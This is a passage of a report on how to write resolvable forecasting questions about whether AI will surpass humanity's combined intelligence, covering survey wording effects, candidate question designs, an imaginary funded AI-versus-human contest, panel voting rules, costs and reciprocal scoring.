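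Forecasters can find a question hard to resolve even when they judge their own predictions. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 20% chance that AI would be able to write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or computer science journal by the end of the year. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. Cotra calls the result ambiguous but "beaten in spirit" in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She also notes that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too. This bias affects almost every question in the field, because AI is easy to train on tasks that are easy to score.

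Resolving a question by its intent may be fine for a private forecast, but people with money at stake tend to insist on the exact wording. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that prediction-market traders now have a rude name for someone who predicted an event correctly but lost the bet on a technicality.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

People can also disagree about a date because they answered differently worded questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence, from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Some respondents forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what was feasible, whether or not anyone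 adopted it.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had found a similar gap, with medians of 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations, so the gap was not a quirk of one sample.

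Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups' forecasts differed. The respondents who forecast occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go, which may have made full automation seem further away. Only the respondents who forecast tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

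A second comparison is easier to interpret because the researchers randomly assigned people to two ways of answering the same question. Half were given years and estimated the probability that machines would outperform people at every task by then. The other half were given probabilities and estimated the year by which machines would be that likely to do so. The median estimate was 34 years away for the first group and 17 for the second.

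These dates are no longer a guide to the future. The same researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, and it took three. The effect of wording is still instructive because it was so large. The date for "every task" moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and that was only a fifth of the gap between the two wordings. Before publishing a question about AI and humanity, its author could give two versions to separate groups of forecasters. A large difference between their forecasts would mean that at least one group had read something into the words that the author didn't intend.

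### Five ways to write the question

Five designs seem possible for a question about whether AI can outperform humanity working together, which is the Davos version of Musk's claim. The table lists each design in the first column and the part of the six-point checklist it handles worst in the second. A false positive means the question resolves yes while organised humans are still ahead, and a false negative means it resolves no after AI has overtaken them.

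| Design | Weakest point | Likeliest false positive | Likeliest false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Task set | The chips exist, but the software isn't good enough | Better software puts AI ahead before the chips arrive |
| Funded contest | Data source, because somebody must pay for it | The human side is badly organised | The strongest AI stays in its developer's laboratory |
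| Open problems registered in advance | Comparator | Few people had seriously tried the problems | The remaining problems need slow experiments or have no solution |
| Adding people to the AI | Threshold | The test is too small to detect what people contribute | People still add a little to an AI that is far ahead of them |
| Panel with a published procedure | Task set and threshold | A spectacular result sways the members | The members keep raising the bar |

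A question about a compute threshold, such as four billion H100 equivalents, is by far the easiest to make resolvable. It would only need a backup source in case Epoch AI stops counting.

For the open problems, an organiser could take 100 from a ranking like Binder's and publish the list before anyone starts. Mathematicians used to resolve about 1% of such problems a year, so they would be expected to resolve three of the 100 in three years. If each solution comes independently, the chance of ten or more at that rate is about one in 900, so a threshold of ten solutions by AI would be well beyond the historical rate. But mathematicians mostly worked on other problems, whereas AI companies would have every reason to concentrate on the published list. Including problems in medicine or materials science would make the list more representative, but the organiser would have to wait for laboratories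 to test the answers.

The fourth design, which comes from the "human obsolescence" test that Genewein and colleagues considered, gives the same problems to an AI working alone and to the same AI working with a team of people. The AI passes if nobody can detect a difference, so too small a sample makes a pass more likely, whereas in most experiments it makes a new finding harder to prove. Suppose the AI solves 80% of problems alone and 85% with human help. A trial with 100 problems on each side would miss that difference about 85% of the time. The organisers would need about 900 problems on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They should also state in advance how small an improvement counts as none, and require the trial to rule out anything larger.

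Under Cotra's definition, AI research reaches "parity" when the leading AI company would be better off losing all its human technical staff than losing its AI agents. This threshold is easy to picture but low for the present purpose, because people could still contribute a great deal after AI reaches it. No company is likely to try both options, so somebody would have to estimate the result.

### What a panel can settle

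A panel can make almost any claim resolvable. The clairvoyant can't judge whether AI is smarter than humanity, but she can say whether seven of nine named people will vote that it is. *Long list of AI questions* resolves hard-to-observe quantities to the best estimate of a "resolution council". In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja lets some questions resolve by agreement among evaluators or by broad public consensus. But forecasters then have to predict how the panel will judge as well as what AI will do. If the members have no shared definition, the question is still vague, because each member can interpret it differently.

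The best-known panel of this kind had a commercial purpose. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to last until OpenAI achieved AGI. According to OpenAI, the two companies agreed in October 2025 that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The programmer Simon Willison has traced the clause through its versions until it ended in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) presented the agreement that replaced it as more predictable. With billions of dollars at stake, the companies evidently preferred not to depend on a panel's opinion about AGI.

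A published procedure would reduce the problem. Before forecasting opens, the organisers could name the panel's members, with equal numbers chosen by optimists and sceptics, and specify the evidence they will read. They could also have the panel vote on a dozen invented cases, such as an AI that beats every company at designing drugs but can't run a clinical trial. Publishing the results would show forecasters roughly what the panel counts as exceeding humanity's combined intelligence.

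The voting rule matters as much as the membership. Suppose there are nine members, and each independently has a 70% chance of judging correctly.

| Votes needed for a yes | Chance of a false positive | Chance of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 54% |

Requiring seven votes almost eliminates false positives, but the panel would miss a win by AI more than half the time. Real panel members read the same news and talk to the same colleagues, so they would often make the same mistakes, and adding members would do less to reduce either kind of error.

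### A question in full

The funded contest is the only one of the five designs in which a human collective and an AI system attempt the same work. The imaginary contest at the start of this report had one team of 1,000 engineers. The version below is also imaginary, but it covers more fields and closes some of the loopholes.

Its headline would be "Will AI beat two organisations of 600 specialists on at least 18 of 24 technical problems in autumn 2031?"

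| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| System | Any developer may enter one AI system, released or unreleased, in a qualifying round in May 2031. The winner becomes the AI entry. Its developer hands over a sealed copy on 1 August, and nobody may alter or help it after that. |
| Comparator | The foundation running the contest hires two organisations by open tender. Each assigns 600 specialists full time. The two work separately, and the better of their results on each problem is the human result. |
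| Tools | Both sides may read anything published before 1 August 2031 and use any software released before 2022. The AI may also write its own software, as may the people. |
| Budget | Each organisation gets $30 million for wages. The AI gets computing worth $30 million at public prices. |
| Tasks | Outside specialists secretly write 240 problems, 40 each in mathematics, software, chip design, engineering, biology and logistics. A public lottery on 1 September picks four from each field. Every problem comes with a test that gives a numerical score. |
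| Margin | The AI must score higher than the human result on at least 18 problems. Ties go to the people. |
| Date | Both sides submit their work by 30 November 2031. |
| Source | The foundation deposits the problems, the work and the scores in two public archives by 30 June 2032. |
| Fallback | The foundation drops any problem that it can't score, and the AI must win three-quarters of the rest. Three arbiters, named before forecasting opens, settle disputes by majority vote. If fewer than 18 problems remain, or the foundation publishes no results by the deadline, the question is void. |

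The system clause allows unreleased models because a company's best AI may be months ahead of anything the public can use. The seal keeps the developer from training the AI on the 24 problems once the lottery has selected them. A leak before the seal would do limited damage, since each of the 240 problems has only a one-in-ten chance of being selected. The clause can't force a company to enter, so the foundation should offer a large prize.

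Hiring two organisations guards against bad management. If one collapses into quarrels, the other can still set the standard. It also makes it harder for the AI to win, since the AI would come first on only a third of the problems if all three were equally good. Each organisation has 600 people for 24 problems, an average of 25 per problem, but its managers may put 200 on one and give up on another, and the contest partly measures how they use that freedom.

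The rule on software excludes modern language models, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but it leaves engineers most of the programs they need. Supervisors would have to control the computers to enforce it. Both sides may read recent publications, so that neither starts with newer science than the other.

Equal budgets prevent the AI's developer from winning by spending a billion dollars on computing. The $30 million is the cost of 600 people working about 500 hours each at $100 an hour. Computing is charged at public prices because a company that owns data centres could otherwise charge itself almost nothing. Money is the one resource that both sides can freely convert into whatever they need, but a sceptic might prefer to give them equal electricity or equal time, and that choice could change the winner.

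Numerical tests prevent the judges' taste from affecting the result. A chip design might be scored on its speed at a fixed size and power, and a protein on how tightly it binds to its target in a laboratory. Requiring such tests excludes persuasion, diplomacy and literature. Spreading the problems across six fields prevents a narrow victory, because an AI that won all 16 problems in four fields would still need two wins in the other two fields.

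The margin allows for luck. If the AI and the better organisation were evenly matched, the AI would have a 50% chance on each problem and would win 18 or more only 1.1% of the time. An AI with an 80% chance on each problem would reach 18 about 81% of the time, so the question would give a false negative in almost a fifth of contests with such an AI. Doubling the number of problems would help, but each would then have half as many people working on it.

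Submissions close in November because Musk's Davos deadline runs to the end of 2031, and the seven months after that are for laboratory tests. The fallback rules are detailed because most questions that fail do so over such details. The research company FutureSearch found this when it built an automatic question writer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an expert carefully resolve 100 of its questions. Three needed to be annulled because the data were unavailable. In two cases the named source didn't publish the figure, and in the third a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

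Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their system's questions have to be annulled, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. Their questions ran for less than three months. If an event like the shutdown ruins 1% of questions every quarter, it would ruin about 18% over five years. The 1% rate is very uncertain because it comes from one case in a hundred, but it suggests why a question about 2031 needs two archives and a date on which it becomes void.

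Even a perfectly run contest would have two problems. Thirteen weeks may be too short for a large organisation to develop its advantages, so a yes might mainly reflect the AI's speed. A year-long contest would address this, for about $120 million in wages per organisation. The second problem is that 1,200 people are a tiny part of humanity. Spending more would not solve this, but the foundation could run a smaller contest beforehand with 60 people on each side. If the larger organisations did far better against the same AI, that would be a reason not to extrapolate from 600 people to everyone.

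### Money and organisers

Human wages and the AI's computing come to $90 million. Writing the problems, supervising the computers and testing the results might bring the total to about $100 million. By comparison, *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* describes a forecasting contest with a prize fund of $30,000 for 44 bots. The preliminary contest with 60 people on each side could cost about $10 million if every expense shrank in proportion, though the cost of good tests wouldn't fall tenfold just because fewer people took them.

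The other designs cost far less. Nine panel members working ten days each at $1,000 a day would cost $90,000. For a list of mathematical problems, checking each solution would cost about $1,000 by Binder's estimate, and the AI companies would pay for the attempts. Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes to resolve an ordinary question, and resolving a question about a compute threshold would take about as long.

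An AI company could easily afford the contest but should not run it, since the result would affect its share price. A national science academy or a standards laboratory would be a better organiser. Companies and sceptics could both contribute money, as long as the foundation held all of it before forecasting opened and no contributor had a say in choosing the problems. The forecasting site would only host the question.

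Another advantage of a funded contest over a bet between two famous people is that neither has to agree to it. The foundation could invite Musk and Marcus to record their probabilities before the lottery. If they declined, other people's forecasts could still be scored.

### Scoring forecasts that may never resolve

Some precise questions have no observable answer, such as the comparison with 30,000 experts who have only the technology of 2010, or a question about a contest that is declared void. Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward careful forecasts on such questions. The organisers put skilled forecasters into two separate groups, and each person predicts the median forecast of the other group. Each person's penalty is the squared difference between their prediction and that median. If the median is 20%, someone who predicted 25% gets a penalty of 0.0025 and someone who predicted 60% gets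 0.16.

The method depends on what forecasters expect each other to do. If each forecaster expects the other group to research the question honestly, the best way to predict that group's median is to research the question too. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) notes that other outcomes are possible. Everyone could answer zero without doing any research and get a perfect score, because nobody gains by being the only one to work hard. To prevent this, the paper proposes recruiting people with strong records, at least some of whom the others trust to make an effort.

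Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities about three weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group could win prizes for being close to the truth. A second could win them for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both beat the third. On another measure, which included how well people described their uncertainty, the second group did slightly but significantly worse than the first.

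This is good evidence that people will work for such a score, but only limited evidence for reciprocal scoring as the researchers propose to use it. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the participants were predicting a panel of experts, not one another, which is closer to proxy scoring, where a trusted estimate is used in place of the true answer. The questions also resolved within weeks, and accuracy in forecasting next month's oil prices may not carry over to forecasts about AI in 2031. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, nevertheless recommends the method for long-range scenarios, as a supplement to ordinary scoring.

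Private information is a particular problem with AI. Suppose an employee of an AI company has seen an unreleased model and thinks the contest has a 70% chance of resolving yes, but expects the other group's median to be 20%. If she is right about the median, she receives a penalty of 0.25 for reporting 70% and none for reporting 20%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups, because someone in the other group will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But this assumes that they have access to the information, and outsiders don't have access to a company's secrets.

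Reciprocal scoring also rewards mistakes that everyone shares. When top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, someone who said 60% would have scored poorly under reciprocal scoring, even though that forecast would have looked prescient by November. AI forecasters make this worse, since copies of one model in both groups could predict each other's answers almost perfectly, however inaccurate those answers were. Organisers would have to limit each model to one group.

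For questions that will take decades to resolve, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* proposes a series of two-year contracts, renewed until the final date, so that bettors have something at stake before the end. A forecasting site could similarly score people every two years on how well they had predicted its next forecast. This would reward people who noticed new evidence early, but also people who anticipated a fashion among forecasters.

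The contest could combine both kinds of scoring. Forecasters would give the probability that the AI would win if the contest took place. They would get an ordinary Brier score if the contest was held and a reciprocal score if the question became void, so their work would still be useful if the contest wasn't funded. But reciprocal scoring can't fix a vague question. If the two groups forecast whether AI will be "smarter than all of humanity collectively", each person's best strategy is to guess how the others will read the phrase.
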